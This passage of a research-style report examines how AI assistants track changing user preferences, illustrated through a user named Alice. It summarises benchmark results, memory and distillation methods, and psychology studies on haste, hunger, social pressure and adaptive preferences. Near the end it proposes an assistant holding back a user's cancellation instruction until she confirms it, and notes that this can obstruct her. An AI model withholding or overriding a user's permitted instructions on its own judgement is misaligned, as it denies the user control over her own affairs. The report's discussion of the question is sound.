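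Xie and colleagues tested the system on product reviews and research abstracts that people had written over the years, taken in chronological order. They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how closely the words in a generated text match those in the person's own text. On reviews, the updating system scored 0.336, a static version of it 0.329, and the model without personalisation 0.279. On abstracts the scores, in the same order, were 0.405, 0.401 and 0.399. Updating raised the scores, but on reviews most of the gain came from personalising the model at all.

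People's reviews change over time. The average similarity between two reviews by the same person was 0.49 for reviews written less than a week apart and 0.44 for those written more than two years apart. But their preferences might not have drifted, because someone who reviews a tent one year and a pushchair the next will use different words even if they judge both by the same standards.

The researchers therefore also built a test in which they knew exactly what had changed. Artificial users liked or disliked four film genres, and a second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and omitted the rest. The updating system predicted the reversed preferences correctly every time and the omitted ones 99.7% of the time. The static version got only 1% of the reversed preferences right. A model with the whole history in its prompt got about 50% right, which is no better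 than guessing.

Those scores are impressive, but a contrary rating in one of the four genres always meant a real change. The system could learn to always follow the latest rating, since it trained on 96,000 examples in which doing so was right. A system that followed this rule with Alice would mistake her choice on one tired evening for a lasting change in her diet.

### Drift that follows a script

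For nearly all the drift in these experiments, the researchers decide when preferences will change, how far and for how long, and then measure how quickly the system catches up. If they didn't set the changes themselves, they couldn't tell whether it had caught up. Xie and colleagues used real writers' histories, but nobody knows when, or even whether, those writers' preferences changed.

The scripts also tend to be convenient, in that preferences move once, usually a long way, and then stop. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy deliberately left out continuous drift, calling it unrealistic because preferences settle after a period of change. That may be true of someone who has just moved house or become a parent, but it is less true of seasonal shoppers or people whose taste in music keeps developing for decades. A system that does well once the changes have stopped might never catch up with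 someone whose preferences keep changing.

### When drift and noise fit the same data

Even with years of data from real people, better algorithms couldn't remove the problem that noise and drift can make ratings vary by the same amount. Suppose an assistant knows only that the difference between one of Alice's stew ratings and the next has a variance of 2. In the model behind the Kalman filter, that variance equals q + 2r, where q is the variance of the drift and r is the variance of the noise. It could be pure noise (q = 0, r = 1), pure drift (q = 2, r = 0), or a mixture such as q = 1 and r = 0.5. The right long-run gain is 0 for pure noise, 1 for pure drift and 0.73 for the mixture, so the same variance could justify ignoring each new rating or believing it completely.

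With a long record of ratings, the assistant can tell noise from a real change in Alice's preferences if the noise in each rating is independent of the noise in the last. Her rating for stew will usually drop after one that is too high by chance, but not after a real rise in her liking for it. The assistant can therefore estimate the noise from how often her ratings reverse.

Moods violate this assumption because they last. Alice's preference might be fixed while her moods push her ratings up or down for weeks at a time. Or she might have no such moods, and her preference itself might shift for weeks and then return. If the shifts follow the same pattern in both cases, the two explanations give every possible series of ratings the same probability, so more ratings could never favour one over the other. The growing prediction errors in *Moral Change or Noise?* are evidence against independent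 noise as the whole explanation, but they could come from slowly fading moods as well as from changing preferences.

Both accounts also predict the same ratings next month, so which one is true makes little difference to tonight's dinner. But if Alice asks to cancel a yearly meal plan, it matters whether she is acting on a new preference or reacting to a bad few weeks.

Only evidence from outside the series of ratings can separate them, and one candidate is how long people take to answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that adding response times to comparisons can identify a reward function that the comparisons alone can't, because response times carry information about the strength of a preference. If Alice orders a burger instantly after months of salads, she probably wasn't torn between the two. But a strong craving would make her choose just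 as quickly, so response times are better at ruling out indifference than at ruling out moods.

A system can at least avoid settling on one explanation too early. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a system that keeps several plain-language explanations of a user's current preference, scores each by how well it predicts the user's latest choice, and retains the plausible alternatives. But if two explanations predict the same choices, their scores can't distinguish them. The assistant then needs something like a remark from Alice that work has been awful lately, or that she is sick of lentils. One such remark could be more useful than the 22 ratings, if the assistant notices it.

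## Do current AI assistants notice when a user's wishes have changed?

In tests, language models have had much more difficulty inferring an unstated change in a user's preferences than following a stated one. If Alice tells her assistant to order curry instead of stew, it only has to follow her latest instruction. But if she mentions that she has started training for a marathon and says nothing about food, the assistant has to infer that she now wants bigger meals.

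### Following a change the user states

To test the first task, researchers need conversations in which someone changes their mind but the final request still has a known right answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) takes a question with a checkable answer, makes it the user's last request, and invents earlier messages that lead up to it. In those messages, the user may reveal a detail late (they are vegan), revise a detail (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a restaurant after finding one). The main test has two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages.

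Nearly all nine models did worse in these conversations than when they got the whole task in one message. GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, with each kind of change separately and with all six together.

| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
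| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revising a detail, the closest match to Alice's curry, did little to lower scores. GPT-5.5 scored two points lower in mathematics and three points lower in database queries after two revisions, compared with 11.5 and 15 points lower after two switches of task. (Its coding score rose four points after revisions, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 50.) Someone who finds a restaurant and then moves on to booking it has switched tasks without changing their mind, so much of the drop in mathematics comes from the model losing track of a longer job.

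Tack and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate check. After each message, they asked the older GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model graded its answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% after two revisions but 82% after two switches.

Some of the most extreme scores have even less to do with changed wishes. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on the coding conversations, although they had solved 56 to 84% of the same tasks from a single message. The models could make at most 100 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, per message. Several of them, including GPT-5.1, reached this limit, mostly by searching and reading. The researchers doubled the limit for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 because those models reached it more readily, and they scored 72% and 76%.

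### Changes or just more messages?

Conversations with more changes also have more messages, and extra messages might cause errors by themselves. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of changes from the effect of length with a benchmark called IntentFlux. Its simulated users add, replace and withdraw requirements before asking for a final answer. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the benchmark only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that ignores the withdrawal loses credit. The table shows the percentage of 125 tasks on which each model earned full credit.

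| Model | One message | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

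The first column looks low because 42 of the tasks require a piece of writing, and full marks for those are almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned them. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 from a single message but only 33 in the conversations with the most changes.

To measure the effect of conversation length, the team gave Qwen3.5-122B all the requirements at the start and then padded the conversation with messages confirming that nothing had changed. Counting partial credit, the model averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the padded conversations, and 0.469 in equally long conversations with revisions. Length alone therefore explains about 0.04 of the 0.31 drop. In school mathematics, however, padding lowered the score from 0.952 to 0.667 and revisions lowered it no further, though that comparison covers only 21 questions.

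However, the rest of the loss may not come from changes of mind. In the padded conversations the model had the whole task from the start, while in the others it received the task piece by piece. A fair comparison would need a user who reveals the task gradually and never changes anything.

### A rejected change still does harm

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. In one of its 414 tasks, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through, the user suggests making it two bags. In one version the user then accepts the change, so the answer becomes $150, while in another the user rejects it and the answer is still $300. A third version has no suggestion, only two questions about why the number of bags matters. The table shows the average accuracy of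 eight models, in percent.

| What the user does | In one message | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0 |
| Suggests a change and accepts it | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Spreading a task over several messages lowers performance by 36 points, even when the user changes nothing. An accepted change lowers it by another 5.6 points and a rejected one by another 8.1. But two clarifying questions alone lower it by 4.4 points, so an accepted change does only about one point more damage than a harmless interruption, and a rejected change does 3.6 points more.

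The single-message results are better evidence that merely mentioning a change does harm, because nothing else interrupts the task. Adding a suggestion and its immediate rejection to the end of the message lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, even though the right answer did not change. Repetition increases the harm. In longer conversations with four of the models, four rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while the same number of messages with clarifying questions lowered it by 8.1.

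When a rejection turned a right answer into a wrong one, the rejected content appeared in the response about 60% of the time. The researchers counted any appearance, including in explanations, so some responses may have mentioned it only to dismiss it, but others clearly used it. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 for each of 20 jobs and Jenny earns $0.50, so he makes $6 more. The user suggested raising his rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. Similarly, if Alice writes "or maybe the burger? No, forget it", an assistant may be slightly more likely to get her a burger.

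The problem is worse in some newer models than in others. When the user revealed the task gradually and changed nothing, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 63% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61%. After a rejected change, GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 54% and Claude Sonnet 5 only to 58%. An accepted change didn't lower Claude Sonnet 5's score. The clarifying questions hurt it most, lowering its score to 54%, mainly because of errors in code.

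### Inferring a change nobody states

Alice's marathon training is harder to turn into a test. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues script the changes themselves, deciding on the preferences first and writing the conversations afterwards:

1. A program gives a simulated user a set of linked preferences, so that a new diet, for example, can affect which restaurants they like.
2. Over six months, life events happen to the user. Each has a 15% chance of changing some preferences, a rate the team based on its survey of everyday preferences. When a change is due, a language model invents an event that would explain it and picks new values for two to five linked preferences.
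3. Language models write the conversations to fit the user's preferences at that point. One conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations may reflect the new preferences, but in some histories the event is the only evidence.
4. The test then asks which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old one.

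One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she likes replies with stories and imagery. By the end of November, after a fire at the restaurant and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. A model that still relies on her September preference will choose the reply that tells her an inspiring story, but the correct reply gives her three things to do.

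The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's history is about as long as a 400-page book, and the models can read all of it unless it exceeds their input limit.

None of the 25 models in the main test did well. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When they were wrong, all 25 favoured the outdated reply, which made up 29.2% of errors on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

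That excess is modest and depends on which language model wrote the questions. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, which made up less than a quarter of the total. The share was 25.7% on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, about what chance would produce.

A second measure is more consistent across the three sets. On average, the models were 2.7 points less accurate about preferences that had changed than about those that hadn't, but they got even the unchanged ones right only 27.9% of the time. The larger problem for most of these models is working out what the user wants at all, and a change makes that slightly harder.

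### Why some models score below chance

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that all five models they tested answered wrongly without the conversation history. This left 9.4% of the 45,006 candidate questions.

This filter stops a model from succeeding by picking the reply that would please most people. But it also means the right reply is usually one that models are unlikely to pick by default. A model that misses the relevant evidence and falls back on its general judgement will therefore do worse than random guessing. When the team also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by about 12 points. So the 52.8% doesn't mean that an assistant would misread its user half the time in ordinary use.

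The right answers are also somewhat debatable, since a life event rarely dictates a particular preference. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues gave three people the user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked what the user would want now. The majority chose the intended answer on 87% of the questions, but all three chose it on only 70%. But the models averaged only 29.9% on the questions where all three agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of their errors.

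### What one extra sentence does

The team also tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. Given the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Gemini 4 Argon's score is well above Claude Opus 4.5's 52.8%, although the two models weren't tested on the same set of questions.

The researchers then kept only the conversations showing the old preference, the one about the event, and any that reflected the new preference. This cut the history to about a thirtieth of its usual length, but even with only the relevant evidence, the models were no better at inferring the change, scoring 27.0% and 58.0%.

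Finally, the team added one sentence in which the user stated their new preference. Accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that avoided the key words raised accuracy almost as much, so the models weren't just matching words in the sentence to words in the right reply.

GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong even when the change was stated explicitly, so failing to infer the change isn't its only difficulty. It may also have trouble telling which reply fits a preference. When the researchers showed the two models one reply at a time and asked which of five preferences it expressed, both were right about 82% of the time.

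Alice should therefore tell the assistant that she wants bigger meals now that she is training. This is easy if she has noticed the change herself, but people often don't notice when their own wishes change.

### Changes that leave more traces

Other benchmarks give the models more evidence. Jiang and colleagues built one from pooled social media activity. It includes questions whose answer depends on a preference that has changed or a temporary interest that has expired, such as one tied to a trip. Eight combinations of model and memory system scored between 56.9% and 79.7% on these questions. In a related task, the user had moved to another city without mentioning it and then asked for something local. Seven of the eight combinations scored between 46.7% and 53.3%. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searching the user's files as an agent, scored 70%.

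These scores can't be compared directly with those on HorizonBench, since the models wrote their own answers and the questions hadn't passed through the same filter. The data may also suit some models better than others. GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated users' profiles and much of their activity, and was the model in the highest-scoring combination.

Preferences can also change more than once. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who loves intense hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and takes up gentle trail walks after recovering. A system that knows only the first or second stage will give bad advice. The paper's PersonaMem-Evo test has 505 questions about such histories and is part of a larger suite that also covers changing software and computer workflows. AI agents averaged 39.6% across the whole suite.

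### Why searching and summarising often fail

Many assistants search a long history for the passages that seem most relevant to the current request rather than rereading all of it. This works well for stated facts. If Alice once said she is allergic to peanuts, a search for "peanuts" will find that remark. But her remark about the marathon doesn't mention dinner, so a search for her food preferences will probably miss it and return her old requests for salad.

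When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten messages that best matched the question, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Searching by meaning instead of by shared words did no better.

Taking notes didn't help either. The team told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to read the relevant conversations, write down any preference that had changed and why, and then answer from their notes. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 27.0% to 21.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon's dropped from 58.0% to 42.0%. A model can't write down a change it hasn't detected, and its notes also leave out details that might have helped it later.

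Summaries did help in one case, the tests by Jiang and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% on changed preferences when it worked from a running written summary and 73.1% when it read the full history. One likely reason is that the users in these tests showed each new interest through many clicks and posts, so it could be recorded in a summary without being inferred from a single event.

Summarising has a different weakness when users state their changes openly. A summary can keep both the old requirement and the new one without marking which still applies. It can also keep a conclusion that rested on the old requirement. Suppose Alice is planning a dinner for a vegetarian guest, and her assistant rules out the steakhouse. If the guest cancels, the assistant should drop the vegetarian requirement and stop ruling out the steakhouse. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the IntentFlux tasks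 to test two existing systems that compress the conversation. The systems scored 0.354 and 0.392, while the same model alone scored 0.367.

Xu and colleagues suggest keeping a history of changes to the assistant's memory. Whenever their system revises something it has stored about the user, it records the old version, the new one, the reason and the evidence. It can then look up that record when a question depends on how the user's preferences developed. Keeping this history raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average across the whole suite.

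### Keeping a list of what still applies

Zhang and colleagues built a system called StateForge to deal with outdated requirements. After each message from the user, a language model updates a list of the requirements that still apply, deleting anything the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The system then places the list just before the user's latest message in the main model's input. A final check compares the answer with the format the user asked for and can trigger a new attempt.

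StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. The score reached 0.549 when the researchers supplied the true list instead of the tracker's estimate, so better tracking would help. But even with a perfect list, the model scored far below the 0.778 it reached when it saw only the final task. The model could still see the old conversation, and something in it continued to cause errors.

Tack and colleagues found much the same in database conversations where the task changed. Repeating all of the user's current wishes at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message.

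It isn't clear that StateForge's list produced the gain. In a rerun against two simpler systems that just recapped the conversation with a similar amount of computing, StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441. Neither difference was statistically significant. The unaided model's score also varied between experiments, from 0.367 here to 0.469 in the test of conversation length, so scores are only comparable within an experiment.

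The tracker doesn't have to be a large model. One with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, although one with 2 billion did much worse. An assistant could therefore run a small tracker alongside its main model using modest extra compute.

### Training models to follow the final request

Developers can also train a model to track changes by itself. Models do much better when they see the whole task in one message, and Chen and colleagues use this to train them. They make two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees only the final version of the task, while the student sees the whole conversation, including any rejected or replaced requirements. The student writes an answer, and training moves its prediction for each next word closer to the teacher's. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and the student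 works without the teacher once training ends.

The new method raised average accuracy across four fairly small models from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for training them to copy the teacher's finished answers. Its advantage was clearest for accepted changes. For rejected changes, it did no better than copying (38.6% against 39.1%), so a suggestion that the user has dropped can still mislead the models.

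Zhang and colleagues used distillation to train a 35-billion-parameter model to update the user's requirements as part of its own reasoning. This raised its score from 0.296 to 0.461 without a separate tracker, though its score on single messages fell from 0.745 to 0.718. They also used distillation to train the 2-billion-parameter tracker, which raised the system's score from 0.266 to 0.445, about the same as with the largest tracker.

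Chen and colleagues' method requires the correct final request for every training conversation. The benchmark supplies it, but for real conversations someone would have to reconstruct it, which is the task that is difficult for the model. The experiments also cover only changes that users state. HorizonBench records every preference and what changed it, so it could supply training examples for unstated changes, but Li and colleagues leave this for future work.

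### What simulated users leave out

The users in these conversations are computer programs. In the main experiments by Tack and colleagues, a rule-based program writes the messages and signals a change with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Each message contains only one kind of change, and the users have no personal style and make no typing errors. Real people are often less clear. Alice might write "something lighter maybe?" and mean tonight, this week or from now on.

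Simulated users also don't react much to what the assistant does. Chen and colleagues use a language model to play most of the user's part, telling it to keep its replies short, ask no questions, and neither repeat nor confirm anything the assistant has calculated. If the assistant works out the price of two bags of onions after the user has settled on four, the simulated user won't object. A real person might well spot the mistake, so these tests could make assistants look worse than they are in practice. An assistant's answer can also change what a person wants, but the tests leave this out because they schedule every change in advance.

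The research teams checked whether their simulated users followed their scripts. Chen and colleagues inspected 2,317 messages that were meant to convey part of a task and found that 98.6% did so properly. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 messages and found that 96% made the intended change. These checks don't show that real people talk the way the simulated users do.

The tests also simplify how people change their minds. The user always accepts or rejects a suggestion, so there is always a right answer. In a real conversation, Alice might suggest the burger, get distracted and never return to it. She might also accept a change without much conviction, and an assistant would then be wrong to treat it as settled.

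For unstated changes, the larger problem is that a language model invented both the event and its effect. The effects may be typical of what language models generate, while real people react less predictably. Marathon training could make Alice want bigger meals, lighter ones, or the same meals an hour earlier. In the survey by Li and colleagues, fewer than one event in five was followed by a large change in several related preferences. An assistant that inferred a new preference every time Alice mentioned some news would therefore often be wrong. HorizonBench's main scores don't measure how often models make this mistake.

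The multiple-choice format also forces the model to choose one of five replies. Alice's assistant could instead ask her whether the training has changed what she wants for dinner.

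## How can preferences formed under pressure be elicited and interpreted?

If the assistant asks Alice what she wants for dinner, her answer depends partly on when it asks. She may be running for a train, hungry, sitting beside a colleague who can read her screen, or choosing between the only two places that deliver to her street. Haste, strong feeling, other people and a lack of options can all affect what she says in different ways.

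Pressure can change what Alice prefers, so that she really does rank the burger above the salad, perhaps only for an hour. The assistant then needs to find out whether the change will last, and waiting may be enough. Pressure can also change only what she tells the assistant. If she is hiding her ranking from someone, she will probably still be hiding it next week, so she needs a safer way to answer.

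### Haste

*Tempus fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) reports two experiments in which time limits changed how people treated losses but not gains. An earlier version (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2011) describes one experiment in detail. The researchers gave 176 students in Amsterdam either a minute or four seconds for each choice between risky options. In one choice, students could lose €10 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing €20. Both options lose €10 on average, so the choice shows a student's attitude to risk.

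In choices like this one, unhurried students took the safe option 46.7% of the time and hurried students took it 60.1% of the time. When the same kind of choice involved winning money, the figures were 73.9% and 71.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. If haste had only made answers more random, it would have pulled every figure towards 50%, but hurried students facing losses moved further away from it.

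Haste made people more cautious about some gambles and less cautious about others. In choices that mixed gains and losses, hurried students avoided gambles with one conspicuous loss 17 percentage points more often, but accepted gambles with one conspicuous gain 25 points more often. They seem to have looked mainly at their chance of breaking even. No single correction would undo both effects, but showing each option's average result reduced both by about 12 points, with or without the time limit.

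Experiments like these lose data from people who miss the deadline. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* shows that ignoring those people can greatly change conclusions about how people perform under time pressure. Few people dropped out of the comparisons above, but an assistant that learns only from offers people accept before they expire could be missing much more data.

In other situations, time pressure barely changes the main choice people make. Barcelo and Capraro (2019), in *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions*, gave each participant a number, such as 19, and a list of 26 sums of money. Participants had to report their number and earned the sum at the position they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Without a time limit, 84.1% were honest, compared with 82.3% under a 15-second limit. Earlier studies had found effects in both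 directions, but Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, studied 764 people and also found no significant overall effect of time pressure on cheating.

The time limit did change which lie people told. The number who claimed the largest sum fell from 43 to 12, while the number who claimed a smaller sum that was still higher than its neighbors in the list rose from 5 to 34. Those who lied under the limit presumably also wanted the most money but ran out of time to find the largest sum. In the same way, if Alice has a minute to order and picks the third dish on the menu, her choice may reflect how far she read rather than which dish she would like most.

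### Hunger and other strong feelings

The economist George Loewenstein has argued that people in one emotional or bodily state are bad at predicting what they will want in another. This is the hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" means hungry, frightened, aroused or otherwise worked up. In one of his experiments, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, because they hadn't foreseen how curious they would become.

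Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested the gap with food. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack they would get in a week, either fruit or something like crisps or a chocolate bar. Half chose right after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some would get the snack after lunch and some in the late afternoon. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of people who switched.

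| When choosing in advance | When eating | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Chose one when it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

People took their future hunger into account, but their hunger when asked also affected their answers. Of those who would eat the snack after lunch, 44% chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when asked and 26% if they weren't. Among those who would eat it in the late afternoon, the gap was 22 percentage points.

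The last column shows a separate effect. About seven in ten of the people who had planned to eat fruit changed to an unhealthy snack when the time came, and only about one in twenty switched the other way. This happened even when people were in the same state on both days, so an empathy gap can't explain it. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to the present.

They show with a numerical example how this can reverse a choice. Suppose a healthy option is worth 25 immediately and 200 later, an unhealthy one is worth 100 immediately and 100 later, and people count everything in the future at half its value. Someone choosing for right now values the healthy option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150. Someone choosing for next week halves everything, which gives 112.5 for the healthy option and 100 for the unhealthy one. The person now prefers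 the healthy option, although the value of each food to them hasn't changed.

### Other people

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It is the clearest case of pressure that, at least at first, changes only what people say they want. Kuran also argued that public lies can eventually change private opinion, because people stop hearing the arguments for the other side.

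Public opinion can therefore turn very quickly. Suppose ten colleagues all privately dislike their team's lunch restaurant. One will complain regardless, two will complain once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine others to go first. Only one person complains, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. If one of the two people who needed two complaints becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person's complaint prompts a third, and soon all ten have complained. An observer would think the whole team had suddenly changed its mind about the food, when everyone had disliked the restaurant all along.

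In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured how far young married men in Saudi Arabia misjudged each other's views. In private, 87% of a sample in Riyadh supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, but nothing new about the merits of women's work. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

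Alice's assistant could misread her in the same way. If she always picks the steakhouse in her team's group chat, the assistant has learned what she is willing to say in front of her team. If she suddenly starts objecting to it, her preference may not have changed, because she may have disliked the steakhouse for years.

### Too few options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to the few options a person has. He distinguished them from preferences that people deliberately reshape, for example by deciding to care less about money, and from preferences that come from experience. Someone who has tried city life and disliked it will still dislike it when a flat there becomes available, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse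 once the person has the option again.

Amartya Sen concluded that people who have long been deprived may stop seeing their situation as bad. His best-known evidence is a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, though the widows were unlikely to have been healthier. The figures fit Sen's conclusion, but they would be the same if the widows knew they were ill and saw no point in saying so. The survey also recorded how people judged their health, which is only indirect evidence of what they wanted.

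An example in Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) helps distinguish hiding a complaint from not having one. Severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water, apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme told them about their situation and their rights. They then began to demand better. The programme may have made it safe to voice a complaint they had been hiding, but if they had no such complaint, it changed what they wanted.

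### Should adaptive preferences count for less?

Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all give reasons to discount adaptive preferences. If satisfying people's preferences were all that mattered, governments could make things better by teaching the poor to want less. Gabriel has the same kind of worry about AI systems that follow the choices of deprived people.

The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who seem to have adapted to their circumstances are often making reasonable trade-offs among bad options. Treating them as unable to judge their own lives is insulting, and acting on that view can leave them worse off. Uma Narayan makes a related point about women who veil in communities that would punish them if they didn't. Many dislike parts of the practice and know exactly what they gain by complying. Khader does think that some preferences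 formed in bad conditions conflict with people's basic wellbeing. She accepts that outsiders may question these preferences, but wants them to do so together with the people concerned.

Suppose Alice works nights because her mother can look after her daughter only then, and she can't afford childcare. The assistant is helping her look for a better job, and she tells it to stop showing her day shifts because she prefers nights. Khader's argument gives reason to think that Alice has judged her options correctly, since a day job would leave her without childcare. Someone who discounts adaptive preferences would say that she has talked herself into liking the only shifts available, so the assistant should keep looking for day jobs, but that would waste her time.

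Khader's side is right about what the assistant should do today. Alice's preference for nights over days is sensible as long as she has no childcare, and the fact that it depends on childcare doesn't mean she is confused. But the assistant should record her lack of childcare along with the preference. If it recorded only "prefers nights", it wouldn't tell her when a nursery with free places opened on her street.

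The dispute is harder to settle if Alice says she would work nights even with free childcare. She may like the quiet, or she may have stopped imagining anything else. Under Elster's distinction, it would help to know whether she wanted day work before childcare became a problem and whether she wants it again once the problem is gone. Good evidence that her preference is adaptive would be a reason to tell her about the nursery, but not to apply for day jobs behind her back.

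### Asking again

Haste and strong feelings usually pass, so the simplest method is to ask again later. The snack experiment shows why the second answer isn't necessarily better. Alice may no longer be hungry after a delay, but if the assistant asks about next week instead of tonight, it also removes the temptation of an immediate reward. If her answer changes, the assistant can't tell which difference caused it.

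The assistant can test whether hunger is affecting Alice's answer by copying the experiment. It could ask about Friday's snack on Monday after lunch and again late on Tuesday afternoon. If she gives the same answer both times, hunger probably isn't the reason for it. If her answers differ, the assistant has to decide which state matters, and Read and van Leeuwen suggest the one she will be in when the consequences arrive. That is good advice about the size of a meal, but less obviously good advice about whether the meal should be healthy, because most people in every group chose the unhealthy snack when it was in front of them.

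The way the assistant asks again also matters. Many people in the experiment felt that they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen, until the researchers reminded them that they could have any snack and denied knowing what they had picked. Asking "Do you still want the salad?" can create the same sense of obligation, so the assistant would do better to ask without mentioning the earlier choice. It should also allow for the possibility that a second answer differs from the first by chance.

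The effects of pressure may also last after it ends. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 159 people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help, and switched a timer on and off every five minutes. People who had not yet been under time pressure changed how they used the help when the timer appeared, and kept using it in much the same way after the timer was switched off. This is only a hint about preferences, which don't have right answers as puzzles do, but asking Alice again a minute after a deadline may be too soon.

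### Cooling-off periods

Consumer law has long used a related method, the cooling-off period, which protects a buyer from a rushed decision without anyone having to prove that it was rushed. The European Union gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and the United States gives them three business days to cancel many sales made at their home.

A cooling-off period is less useful for finding out what someone wants, because most buyers don't cancel, and those who don't may be happy with the purchase or may have forgotten the deadline. Owning something also tends to make people value it more, so someone might keep a coat they would never have bought on a calmer day. Read and van Leeuwen note that people don't foresee this effect.

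An assistant can wait before acting on a preference that may have formed under pressure. If Alice tells it at midnight to cancel her gym membership, it can hold the instruction and ask her to confirm it the next day. If she doesn't reply, the membership continues. But waiting can do harm, for example if the gym charges a yearly fee in the morning. It also lets the assistant obstruct her if it is too quick to decide that she is upset.

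### What response times can recover

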